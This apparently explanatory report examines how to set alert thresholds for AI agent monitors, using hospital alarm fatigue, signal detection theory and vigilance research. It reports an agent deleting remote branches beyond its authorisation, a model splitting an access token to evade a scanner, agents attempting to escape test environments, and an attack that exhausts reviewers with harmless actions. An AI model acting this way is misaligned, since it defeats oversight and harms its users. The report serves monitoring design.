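# Setting Alert Thresholds for AI Agent Monitors: Lessons from Hospital Alarm Fatigue

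## How an agent monitor raises an alert, and what hospitals mean by alarm fatigue

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies that run agents often also run a monitor, which is software that reads what an agent does and scores how dangerous it is. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert, and some alerts go to a person. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also produces more alerts about harmless ones. People have limited time for false alerts, and after enough of them they may stop looking closely at the rest.

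Hospitals have had the same problem with bedside monitors. The alarms sound so often that nurses and doctors may respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue.

### One action from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Some branches are stored on the programmer's own computer, and others, called remote branches, are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them, although the programmer may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this case from the company's log of its own agents' mistakes and uses it to explain the monitor in Claude Code, its coding agent.

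Most actions never reach that monitor. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change the system, such as reading or searching files. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review afterwards. Almost everything else, including a delete command, goes to a separate AI model, the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

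The classifier works in two stages. The first stage uses little compute and gives only a yes or a no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the command, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons step by step about whether the command matches a rule against destructive actions, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised this particular action. Here the deletion is irreversible and the request was vague, so the classifier blocks it.

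A monitor can also give a numerical score, and the operator picks the score above which it sends an alert. In Claude Code, the wording of the instruction serves as the threshold. "Err on the side of blocking" works like a low threshold, and the request for careful reasoning works like a higher one.

The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, without needing to involve a person. Escalation means passing a decision to a person. Claude Code escalates after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, by going back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can also look through recently blocked actions and approve one. If they give permission in conversation instead, it has to be specific. To allow a forced overwrite of a branch, for example, they must name the branch, because a general "go ahead" does not lift the block.

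### Checks before the action and checks after it

Claude Code's classifier is an approval gate, which pauses an action until a person or a classifier allows it. In a simpler gate, the agent asks its user for approval each time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes human approval of risky actions as the usual safety measure across software frameworks for building agents.

An offline monitor reviews an agent's trajectory after the agent has acted. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's instructions, any visible reasoning, its actions and their results. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies use such monitors on the agents they use internally. Separate AI models review the trajectories and flag suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and decide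 how to respond.

Delay has different effects at a gate and with an offline monitor. At a gate, the agent waits for an answer, so a slow one holds up the work but leaves the branches intact. If the monitor misses the command, the command runs. An offline monitor raises its alert after the branches have been deleted. If the alert comes early, someone may still be able to stop the agent before it deletes anything else, and to restore the branches if another copy exists. If it comes late, the agent keeps working in the meantime. If the monitor misses the deletion entirely, the company may learn of it only when a colleague looks for a branch. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time lag between an attack and its detection.

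Some monitors fall between the two. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for software developers, describes one that reads an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can stop the conversation. By then, the agent may already have completed the harmful action, and stopping the conversation does not undo it.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity during the training and testing of its more capable models. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both periods run in full, the activity continues for an hour after it is detected.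 OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* also favours stopping when in doubt. It advises ordinary users to compare the findings with what they wanted the agent to do, and to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether to continue.

All of this depends on reviewer capacity, the number of alerts a person or team can examine properly in a given time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies measure how long their staff take to review and fix an issue after a monitor has correctly flagged it. A surge of flags could lengthen that time until the response comes too late to help, even if every flag is correct.

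These delays favor using a gate, but a gate that judges one action at a time can miss a problem that spans several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case in which a scanner blocked a model's command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable alone. OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user.

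Companies can run both kinds at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier used in the company's cybersecurity tests. When an agent tries to escape the test environment, the classifier blocks the attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Offline monitoring covers most other internal use of Anthropic's frontier agents.

### The four outcomes and the measures that come from them

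An action is either dangerous or harmless, and the monitor either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume a monitor that checks 1,000 actions, 20 of which are dangerous.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous action** | True alert: 18 | Miss: 2 | 20 |
| **Harmless action** | False alert: 49 | Correctly passed: 931 | 980 |
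| **Total** | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow:

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are truly dangerous, before any monitor looks at them: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true: 18 of 67, or about 27%.

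The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and it is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. Here the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in 20, yet nearly three alerts in four are false because harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones. The person who opens the alerts never sees the 931 harmless actions that passed, so their experience depends on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. If only 20 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the same monitor would produce 18 true alerts and 499 false ones.

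Changing the threshold raises or lowers sensitivity and the false positive rate together. Anthropic measured this on its two-stage filter. On 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the false positive rate was 8.5% with the cautious first check alone and 0.4% with the full filter. On 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, though the size of that increase is uncertain with so few cases. The second check therefore prevents about 800 needless blocks in every 10,000 actions but lets more dangerous actions through.

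To use the table, someone must also be able to say which actions are dangerous. Whether the branch deletion was dangerous depends on what the programmer meant. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats risk as a subjective judgment that varies with context and with how much risk people will tolerate. According to OpenAI's documentation, a flag means that the agent's actions need review, and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. Two companies could count the same alert differently, and so publish different rates even if their monitors were identical.

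### A bedside monitor in the same terms

A hospital monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and compares each value with a limit. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* uses terms from the international standard for medical alarms. A value that crosses an alarm limit creates an alarm condition, which means the system classes the situation as actually or potentially dangerous. An alarm signal, usually a sound, then alerts the staff. A nurse has to decide whether to go to the bed at once, finish the current task first, or wait for the sound to stop.

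*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* reports that one intensive care unit's default alarm limits were 50 and 120 beats a minute for heart rate, with a lower limit of 88% for blood oxygen saturation. The unit had earlier lowered that oxygen limit from 90% and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounded from 10 seconds to 15. Both changes make an alarm less likely, as a higher threshold does for an agent monitor, but both may delay help. Hospitals also rank alarms. In the newborn intensive care unit in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, a yellow alarm means a value has crossed a limit without an acute threat to life, while a red alarm means a possible threat to life or a critical device failure.

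Hospital researchers distinguish two kinds of useless alarm. *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management* explains that a false alarm is technically wrong, for instance because a nurse disturbed the measurement while turning the patient. Other alarms rest on a correct measurement but need no intervention. Strictly, "non-actionable" describes only this second kind, but many writers use it for any alarm that needs no response, and that wider sense is more useful for agent monitors. If the programmer did want the remote branches deleted, the block was an alarm of the second kind, because the classifier identified the command correctly but no intervention was needed.

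The definition of an actionable alarm varies. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* counts an alarm as actionable only if staff intervene against a physical deterioration within a certain time, so just checking on the patient does not count. A looser definition would make the same ward's alarms look more useful.

Hospital alarms are only partly comparable to agent monitors. A bedside alarm doesn't pause anything, so it is more like the OpenAI monitor that runs alongside the agent than an approval gate. Agent monitors also have to handle deliberate evasion, which bedside alarms do not, since OpenAI's model tried to find a way around the scanner.

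### Alarm fatigue and two related lapses

Alarm fatigue has no agreed definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it only loosely or not at all. They define it as what happens to staff who keep hearing alarms that sound very often or need no action. The alarms overwhelm their senses and wear them down emotionally, and the staff slowly become less responsive, so they are more likely to respond late or poorly.

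That definition combines a cause, a feeling and a behaviour, which may not occur together, so a nurse may feel worn out by alarms and still answer every one. The distinction matters because researchers measure the problem in different ways. Of the 27 methods that Michels and colleagues found, 16 were questionnaires and six were observations or direct measurements. Behaviour matters most for setting thresholds, so this report uses a narrow working definition of alarm fatigue as slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no response. Early evidence was weak even for this behaviour. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, cautioned that the arguments for making alarms a national priority in the United States rested largely on anecdotal data and safety reports.

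A nurse with alarm fatigue doesn't respond to the alarm, but fatigue can look different with agent monitors. At an approval gate, the agent waits until someone answers, so a user tired of requests clicks "approve" without reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. A reviewer with a queue of offline alerts can close them as false after a glance.

Laboratory psychology describes two other ways people miss things. The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting targets the longer they keep watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the finding to experiments that Mackworth published in 1948. The prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among trained radiologists and airport security officers. For a reviewer who sees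 only alerts, the positive predictive value determines how rare the targets are. Cutting false alerts could therefore both reduce the reviewer's load and make true alerts a larger share of what the reviewer sees.

### The question and the evidence that bears on it

Operators need to set the threshold, rank the alerts and choose who receives them so that people still act on the true ones. Adding alerts does not always improve safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that sending people more decisions can reduce safety, because each decision uses up attention and makes reviewers more likely to approve without thinking.

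Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate when that would happen and where the best threshold would then be. These models rely on assumptions about how quickly reviewers tire, which can come only from observing people. Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can vary the number of false alarms or the rarity of targets while keeping everything else the same. However, the participants are often not professionals. Michels and colleagues found only two laboratory studies of alarm fatigue, and note that experiments of this kind used people from outside healthcare, such as university students.

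Observational studies in hospitals involve real staff and real stakes, but a ward with many alarms may also have sicker patients or fewer nurses, and either could explain a slow response. Trials in which a hospital changes its alarm limits, delays or routing come closest to the decision an AI company faces, but having fewer alarms does not prove that staff answer the remaining ones faster. Any lesson carried over from hospitals to agents is also only an analogy until someone tests it on people who review agents.

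Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one such test, in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. The test directly measures how people respond to approval prompts, although the testers were not working on their own projects.

Companies' reports on their monitors cover real deployments but have gaps. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts written to contain harmful actions), but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

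Case reports can show that a failure happens, but not how often. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, which are simulated tasks a model learns from. Human reviewers dismissed several of those flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

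## Theory: how rare events and limited reviewers should shape a threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alert. The usual calculation comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to pick out electronic signals from noise and psychologists later applied to human judgement. The simplest version covers only the monitor and assumes that someone acts correctly on every alert.

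### The threshold for a monitor on its own

Suppose a monitor has examined an action and puts the probability that it is dangerous at p. The operator can raise an alert or let the action pass. If the action is harmless, the alert wastes a reviewer's time or holds up the agent, at a cost of C_false. If the action is dangerous and nobody hears of it, the damage costs C_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing in this version. An alert therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The operator should alert when silence costs more:

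p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost. The alert threshold then depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alert. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alert, the operator should send an alert whenever the probability that an action is harmful exceeds 1/51, or just under 2%. If a miss costs only five times as much, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%.

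The base rate does not appear in this formula because the probability p already includes it. An equivalent form shows it separately. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given piece of evidence turns up in dangerous actions than in harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. With a base rate of b, the operator should alert when:

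likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (C_false / C_miss)

With a cost ratio of 50:1 and a base rate of 2%, the right-hand side is about 1, so any evidence that points towards danger justifies an alert. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is about 2,000, and only very strong evidence justifies one.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a fuller version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. They credit it to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. They use breast cancer screening to illustrate the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. A radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those numbers to 95 cancers found and 50 healthy women wrongly flagged.

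All of this works only if the monitor's scores are real probabilities. A score of 2 out of 100 means a 2% chance of danger only if someone has compared scores with outcomes. Test sets can mislead because they often contain a far higher share of dangerous actions than real use does. Suppose half the actions in a test set are dangerous, and a certain score corresponds to a 95% chance of danger in that set. A dangerous action is then 19 times as likely as a safe one to get that score (a likelihood ratio of 19). If one real action in 100,000 is dangerous, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 0.02%.

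People are also poor at choosing thresholds by judgement. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants set the threshold for a device that flagged faulty products. The participants knew the fault rate and the payoffs, yet no group chose the best setting. Those who came closest had also seen the device's predictive values, which are how likely a fault was when the device flagged a product and when it did not. An operator choosing a threshold for an agent monitor would probably benefit from seeing these values too.

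### When almost every action is harmless

A hypothetical company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, which is the rate Anthropic measured for its full two-stage filter. The other figures are invented. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and about 4,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its positive predictive value is therefore 9 in 4,009, or about 0.2%.

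The next table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and changes only the false positive rate. The lower rows describe better monitors, because a stricter threshold alone would lower the sensitivity too.

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9 | about 4,000 | about 0.2% |
| 0.04% | 9 | about 400 | about 2% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | about 9 | about 50% |

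Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low predictive value because the dangers are so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the same analysis to cars, where few warnings would come before a real collision. Swets and colleagues give the extreme case of a detector for plastic explosives in luggage, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. By one estimate, it would produce 5 million false alerts for every true one in normal airport use.

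The cost of a miss determines whether such a monitor is worth running. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alert, the 4,000 false alerts cost 4,000 units and the one missed action costs 50. Without the monitor, the company would miss all 10 dangerous actions and lose only 500 units, so it would do better to switch the monitor off or set it to alert much less often. The monitor is worth running at its current setting only if a miss costs more than about 444 times as much as a false alert. That is quite possible: if a false alert takes five minutes to review, 444 of them take 37 hours, and losing an important database could easily cost more than that. But the company would still need 333 hours of review every day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

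Getting from 0.4% to 0.0009% means cutting false alerts by a factor of about 440. Anthropic's second check cut them by a factor of about 21, so two further checks of the same strength would be enough if their mistakes were independent. They probably would not be, because the harmless actions that a careful check still flags are the ones that look most dangerous, and a third or fourth check is likely to flag them too. Each check also discards some true alerts.

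Buyers can make the problem worse by specifying a high sensitivity without mentioning the false positive rate. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly did this. Officials, meanwhile, were asking whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one warning in 20 was true. In the million-action example, about one alert in 445 is true.

### The monitor and the reviewer as one system

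An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models an automatic monitor and the operator who checks the data when alerted as a single detection system. This arrangement is used in automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. In the model, the threshold that gave the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alerts, which is the one designers usually choose, was not the best for the whole system. Taking the operator's workload into account could bring large gains.

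A simple version for agents multiplies two numbers. The system's catch rate is the monitor's sensitivity times the reviewer's sensitivity, which here means the share of true alerts that the reviewer recognises as dangerous. The following figures are assumptions chosen to show the effect:

| Threshold | Monitor flags | Reviewer recognises | System catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 30% | 27% |
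| Strict | 60% | 90% | 54% |

The loose threshold produces so many alerts that the reviewer misses most of the true ones, and the system catches half as many dangerous actions as it does with the strict threshold. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises the monitor's sensitivity by half. That gain disappears if the reviewer's sensitivity falls by a third, from 90% to 60%, and any larger fall leaves the company worse off.

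Even this comparison may overstate the benefit of a loose threshold. Sorkin and Woods assumed that the monitor and the operator work from partly overlapping evidence, so both tend to make mistakes on the same cases. For an agent monitor, this would mean that the extra dangerous actions a looser threshold flags are the ones with the weakest signs of danger, which a person is also likely to find hard to recognise. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods also found that the monitor and person together may outperform the person alone only when the monitor's false positive rate is relatively low.

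A reviewer might ignore alerts because too few are true to be worth opening, as well as from tiredness. Botzer and colleagues show that a person deciding whether to respond faces the same comparison of costs as the operator setting the threshold, with the positive predictive value in place of p. At a cost ratio of 50:1, an alert with a 0.2% chance of being true is not worth opening. In a laboratory experiment by Getty and colleagues, participants mostly responded slowly when few warnings were true, which was close to the best strategy for the bonuses and penalties on offer. Raising the predictive value addresses this reason for ignoring alerts, but urging reviewers to try harder does not.

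### Earlier models of workload and fatigue

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called "learning to defer", in which an AI system handles some cases itself and aims to pass on those that a person is more likely to get right. Early methods set no limit on how many cases people could take and assumed that people's accuracy stayed constant.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each analyst can review. In its method, DeCCaF, one model estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. A program then divides up a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to make the expected cost of errors as low as possible without exceeding any analyst's limit. The method can assign a higher cost to a missed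 fraud than to a wrongly rejected customer.

The DeCCaF experiment used artificial applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and a team of nine simulated analysts and one AI classifier shared the flagged cases. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Loosening the alert threshold so that the false positive rate rose from 5% to 15% cut the share of flagged applications that were fraudulent from about 11% to about 6%. But the simulated analysts are as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first, so the experiment cannot show how overload affects people's judgement.

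*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method for deciding when an AI should pass a case to a person whose accuracy changes with workload. The simulated person's accuracy rises over the first few cases, peaks and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one test, which used everyday photographs, accuracy started at 70% to 90%, peaked at 80% to 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%. Only cases the person handles add to the workload. FALCON learns by trial and error when to pass a case on, based on the current case and the workload so far, and must keep the person's total share of the work within set limits.

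FALCON beat the earlier methods on all four sets of images. The researchers scored each method by its accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between the AI and the person. When each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on, FALCON scored 0.8 points higher than the next-best method with people who stayed accurate and 5 points higher with people who tired quickly. So planning for fatigue helps most when fatigue is severe.

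The tests used only simulated people, although one used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readings. In the model, every case is equally tiring and people recover only between sessions. The task was to sort images into categories, which is quite different from looking for one dangerous action among thousands of harmless ones.

### A simulation with agent actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, applies these ideas to a monitor at an approval gate. Turan collected 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately favouring hard ones. Of these, 54 were ambiguous, such as installing a software package, and 23 were disguised or hostile, such as an encoded deletion command. Another 16 looked alarming, but 12 were harmless. Turan judged 42 of the 125 actions safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 dangerous enough to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and an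 AI model scored the rest for risk from 0 to 100.

Turan then set a cost for each outcome:

| Turan's label | Monitor lets the action run | Monitor escalates to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. To let no dangerous action through, the monitor had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger AI model did only slightly better. Turan notes that the result depends on the chosen penalties, but it also depends on the mix of actions. A quarter of the 125 actions deserved blocking, so even before the monitor scored an action, the chance that it deserved blocking was about 12 times the 2% threshold.

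The second part of the simulation replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of escalations so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to that capacity, the reviewer catches everything. Each further escalation lowers the chance by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th escalation and 20% at the 65th.

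Turan varied the threshold, which changed the share of actions that went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the monitor let it run or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
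| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating all 125 lets 57% through, because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when a cautious monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When a monitor escalated 26% of routine actions, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions. With enough harmless actions, both monitors failed about 80% of the time.

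These results follow from the assumed reliability function, as Turan makes clear. Nobody has fitted that function to people who review agents, and if their reliability declined more slowly, the best escalation rate could be higher. The function also overstates reliability by assuming that fresh reviewers make no mistakes.

The labels are one person's judgement, and other judges might well disagree. To estimate how much, Turan had an AI model label the actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance). In the pragmatic role it labelled 87 actions safe, and in the cautious role only 45. Agreement across the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the labels change with the model's instructions, but it does not measure how much human reviewers disagree.

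The best escalation rates are even less transferable. Two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous in the broad sense of needing approval or blocking, so sending 64% of the set to a person could make sense. A company that escalated the same share of a million mostly harmless actions a day would send its reviewers 640,000 of them. The simulation gives good reason to think that escalating more can backfire, but a company can't use it to choose a threshold.

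### When the cost-based threshold still works

If reviewers can handle the volume of alerts, the cost formula only needs to account for the true alerts they fail to recognise. A reviewer who recognises a share R of true alerts prevents only that share of the damage, so the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + R × C_miss). At a cost ratio of 50:1, the threshold rises from about 2.0% to 2.2% if the reviewer recognises 90% of true alerts. It rises to about 6% if the reviewer recognises only 30%, because each alert then prevents less damage on average.

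Beyond that capacity, every alert causes a second loss by taking attention from later ones. Turan's figures illustrate its size. Each extra alert lowers the chance of catching a later dangerous action by 2 percentage points, and a miss counts as a loss of 50 units, so the extra alert adds a loss of about 1 unit for every dangerous action still to come. For a reviewer who has just passed capacity, one such action ahead doubles the threshold to about 4%, and ten raise it to about 22%. The formula still works if the operator includes this loss, but nobody can know its true size without measuring how reviewers respond to load.

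The formula applies most directly when software blocks the action without human review. A false alert then only interrupts the agent's work, because there is no reviewer to tire out. A company could therefore set one threshold for automatic blocking and another for human review. Swets and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at law schools, which by default admit applicants above one score, reject those below another, and read the applications in between most carefully.

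Hiring more reviewers can change which policy is safest. In Turan's simulation, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could examine all 125 actions without tiring and would catch every dangerous one, so escalating everything would become the safest policy. Doubling a single reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 while still escalating everything cuts the danger that gets through from 57% to 39%, slightly better than the best threshold achieves at the original capacity.

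This is much harder when danger is rare. If each reviewer handled 25 alerts a day, the 4,009 daily alerts in the earlier example would require about 160 reviewers, and each would see a true alert about once every 18 days. Adding reviewers would reduce each person's load, but the predictive value would stay at 0.2%, so the prevalence effect could still cause them to miss the few true alerts they received.

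If alerts can wait, reviewers can take the highest scores first. In Turan's function, a reviewer's reliability depends only on how many alerts came before, so adding low-scoring alerts to the end of the queue cannot make them more likely to miss the ones at the front. Escalating more would never let more danger through, provided the reviewer kept to that order. The warning against escalating too much therefore applies mainly to approval gates, where requests arrive in the order the agent makes them. Offline monitors leave more room to sort alerts and let reviewers rest.

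Letting alerts wait helps with a busy hour but not with a permanent shortage of reviewers. If 4,000 alerts arrive each day and reviewers can examine 3,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day, and reviewers may never reach the lowest-scoring alerts. Some alerts also cannot wait, whatever their score, because the agent may still be doing damage.

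## Laboratory experiments on long watches, rare targets and false alarms

The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes that every alert beyond a reviewer's capacity makes that person slightly more likely to miss the next danger. Experiments with real people show a more complicated pattern, in which people miss more after a long time on watch, when targets are rare, and when many earlier warnings were false. Someone reviewing agent alerts may face all three conditions in one afternoon, but each needs a different remedy. A break can restore a person who has watched for too long, but it does not make true alerts more common.

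### Time on watch

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Participants watched a pointer move around in regular steps, like the second hand of a clock, and reported any double jump. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, double jumps came about 12 times in half an hour, so fewer than 1% of the pointer's movements were targets.

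In the two-hour watch that Mackworth reported in 1948, participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one, so most of the decline came early. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or telling participants how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Hemmerich and colleagues note, however, that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve that fits a whole group. A fixed limit on time at the screen would therefore be too long for some reviewers and needlessly short for others.

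People may detect fewer targets because they have become worse at telling targets from non-targets or because they have become less willing to say "yes". The invented figures below show how to distinguish the two causes.

| | Targets reported | Non-targets reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% |
| Later: equally able, less willing to say "yes" | 60% | 3% |
| Later: less able to tell them apart | 60% | 10% |

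Psychologists call the ability to tell targets from non-targets sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). "Discrimination" is a safer word here, because a monitor's sensitivity is the share of dangerous actions it flags. To calculate d′, researchers convert both percentages to positions on a normal curve and take the distance between them. The result is about 2.1 in the first two rows and 1.5 in the last. The other quantity, the criterion, is how much evidence a person wants before saying "yes". Only the criterion differs between the first two rows.

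Early studies disagreed about which of these explains the decline. By the late 1970s, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman had concluded that discrimination fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, weakened that rule. According to Klein and Feltmate's summary, discrimination fell during the watch in the great majority of conditions and in many kinds of task, with an average effect size of 0.71. Only three conditions combined letters, digits or other symbols with a slow pace and a comparison from memory, which is the combination closest to reading an agent's trajectory and checking it against the user's instructions.

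Thomson and colleagues later challenged how these tasks measure discrimination. Participants rarely report a target that is not there, so when they become more cautious, their correct reports can fall but their false reports barely can. The calculation then wrongly shows a loss of discrimination. To test this, the researchers showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to four-legged animals. For one group, the series also contained animals without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to produce false reports. When the researchers compared responses to the two kinds of animal, discrimination held steady and only the criterion shifted.

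People may also stop looking for a while. They report nothing during such a lapse, which standard calculations can mistake for a change in discrimination or criterion. One recent study that separated lapses, declining discrimination and growing caution found evidence for all three. But when other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set, lapses replaced declining discrimination as the explanation. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of discrimination in every task. The evidence for lapses and growing caution is firmer, though, and neither is a reason to make the display clearer. For example, a reviewer who has stopped reading will miss a dangerous command however well the screen presents it.

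Some of the growing caution may be a reasonable adjustment. People often begin a watch expecting more targets than will come, and they say "yes" less often as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, part of what looks like tiredness is a response to how rare targets are, and a rested reviewer who knows that true alerts are rare may be cautious from the start.

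### Overload and boredom

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that people get worse at watching for rare events because sustained watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than they can restore it. Psychologists had long blamed the decline on too little stimulation. People rate the mental workload of these tasks as high, and they become more distressed and less engaged as they do them. These changes are larger when the task is harder. Grier and colleagues (2003) also attribute failures on these tasks to a decline in mental resources, not to low arousal.

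The rival account is that monotony leads to boredom, and attention drifts to other thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues list evidence for both accounts. Harder tasks often produce a steeper decline, and lack of sleep makes it worse, as the overload account predicts. But people also report more wandering thoughts as a task goes on, and in several experiments they did better when researchers made the task more varied or engaging. A high workload rating is consistent with either account, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull can be tiring.

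Both too much and too little demand may impair performance, which would reconcile the findings. In one recent experiment, performance declined under low and high mental load but not under a moderate load, although a later study did not reproduce the pattern. Another proposal, resource-control theory, assumes that mental resources stay constant while people lose control over where they direct them. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this and found that control fell along with vigilance. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the two declines as fairly small, and another study found no fall in control. Another theory is that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing, in which case motivation matters as much as capacity.

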